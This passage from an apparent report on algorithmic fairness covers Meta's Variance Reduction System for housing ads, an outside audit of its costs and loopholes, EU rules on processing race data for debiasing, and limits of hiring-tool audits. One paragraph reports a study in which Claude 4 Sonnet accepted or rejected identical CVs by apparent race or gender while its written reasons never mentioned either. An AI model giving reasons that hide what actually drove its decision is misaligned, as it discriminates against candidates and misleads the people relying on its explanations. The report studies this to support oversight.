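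The controller receives the direction of the ad's current gap and a representation of the user, but never the user's gender or race. Another model learned this representation from data on ad clicks. Meta excludes gender and race from that model's inputs, but the controller can work only if the representation still carries information about them. If an adversary removed this information, the controller could not select which bids to raise.

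In a two-week live test, VRS reduced the share of housing ads with a gap above 10% by 76% for gender and by 54% for race. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that it and Meta had agreed on compliance targets, and that Meta would remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026. The table gives the minimum share of housing ads that had to meet each limit.

| Views of the ad | Gap of at most 10%: gender | Estimated race | Gap of at most 5%: gender | Estimated race |
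|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | 90.2% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

Like a training penalty, VRS measures an unwanted signal and pushes against it with adjustable strength. Its multiplier plays a role similar to λ. But VRS changes the bids, not the models that predict users' clicks, so the skew in housing ads would probably return if Meta switched VRS off. Unlike a training penalty, which stops acting when training ends, VRS keeps measuring each ad while the ad runs and can respond to a new gap.

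The controller's reward also has no equivalent of a task loss. It depends only on whether raised bids went to the right groups, so it doesn't penalise corrections that make an ad more expensive or reduce its reach.

### What VRS costs advertisers and users

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, measured these effects by running 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched VRS on. The ads were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads. Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours, targeting an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records and balanced by race and gender.

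Imana and colleagues measured the race gap in 18 pairs. It was above 10% in all of them without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The gender gap was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. The team couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience and estimated it from the average audience of the VRS ads, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. The comparison shows that VRS made the audiences of different ads more alike, but it is weaker evidence that they matched the eligible audience.

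The drawbacks of VRS don't depend on that estimate. With VRS, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Without VRS, Meta's system showed the hair product ad mostly to Black users and women. With it, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less in four of six pairs. Equalising access by reducing it for everyone is called levelling down. Mistral's acceptance rates changed in much the same way after Karvonen and Marks edited the model.

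A simpler method avoided much of this cost. The team split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Few advertisers know the race and gender of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on these characteristics, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

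Imana and colleagues also found that the targets allow unfair delivery. Because VRS counts views instead of people, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as having no gender gap. The targets also weight all ads above the minimum number of views equally. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, although the study has no evidence that it did so.

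Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that it applies to ads that advertisers themselves place in these categories. The correction appears to be much weaker for these ads than for housing ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. They tested only one ad, but the result is consistent with the settlement, whose targets apply only to housing.

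### The need for data on gender and race

A developer generally has to know or estimate people's gender or race to penalise a model for using it. Some methods find a bias without such labels, but the developer still needs labels to check that the methods worked. Estimates introduce errors. If they are wrong for a random one in five people, and the groups are equally large, a real gap of 10 points between the groups looks like a gap of 6. A developer who relies on the estimates could then stop correcting too early.

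The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, including racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Gender is not one of these categories, so a developer can use data on gender under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs a further legal basis to apply the penalty to race.

The EU's AI Act permits some use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and a 2026 amendment widened this permission. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the earlier rule, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

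The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they may do so only if synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough. They must also limit reuse of the data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a extends this permission to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models. An earlier version of the text, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, limited the extension to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

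The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards.

The duty to delete the data may make later testing harder. Earlier experiments found that fine-tuning a debiased model can bring the bias back, so a developer needs to repeat the tests after each major change. A company that had deleted its data on race would have to collect new data and show again that it was strictly necessary.

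### What an outside audit cannot show

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but testing a model's answers doesn't reveal how its developer debiased it. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may have favoured women because they overcompensated for a risk of bias. The preference could also have come from the training text or the wording of the prompt. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after debiasing, as Gadhia and colleagues did with OLMo 3. Outsiders can usually query only the finished version of a commercial model.

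Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either one. In one case, its written reason for accepting a Black woman was that her long technical experience outweighed her background in government work. It rejected a White man with the same CV and listed that background among the reasons.

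Customers of a commercial model also can't try the internal edit, because it requires access to the model's representations. They can change the prompt, but anti-bias instructions were unreliable in both audits.

Imana and colleagues could isolate the effect of VRS only because an advertiser's label switched it on. The settlement requires Meta to give the official reviewer, Guidehouse, any information needed to verify compliance, but Imana and colleagues report that Guidehouse recalculates the gaps from totals that Meta supplies. Guidehouse runs no test ads and receives no data on costs, so it could confirm that Meta had met every target without discovering that the ads reached fewer people.
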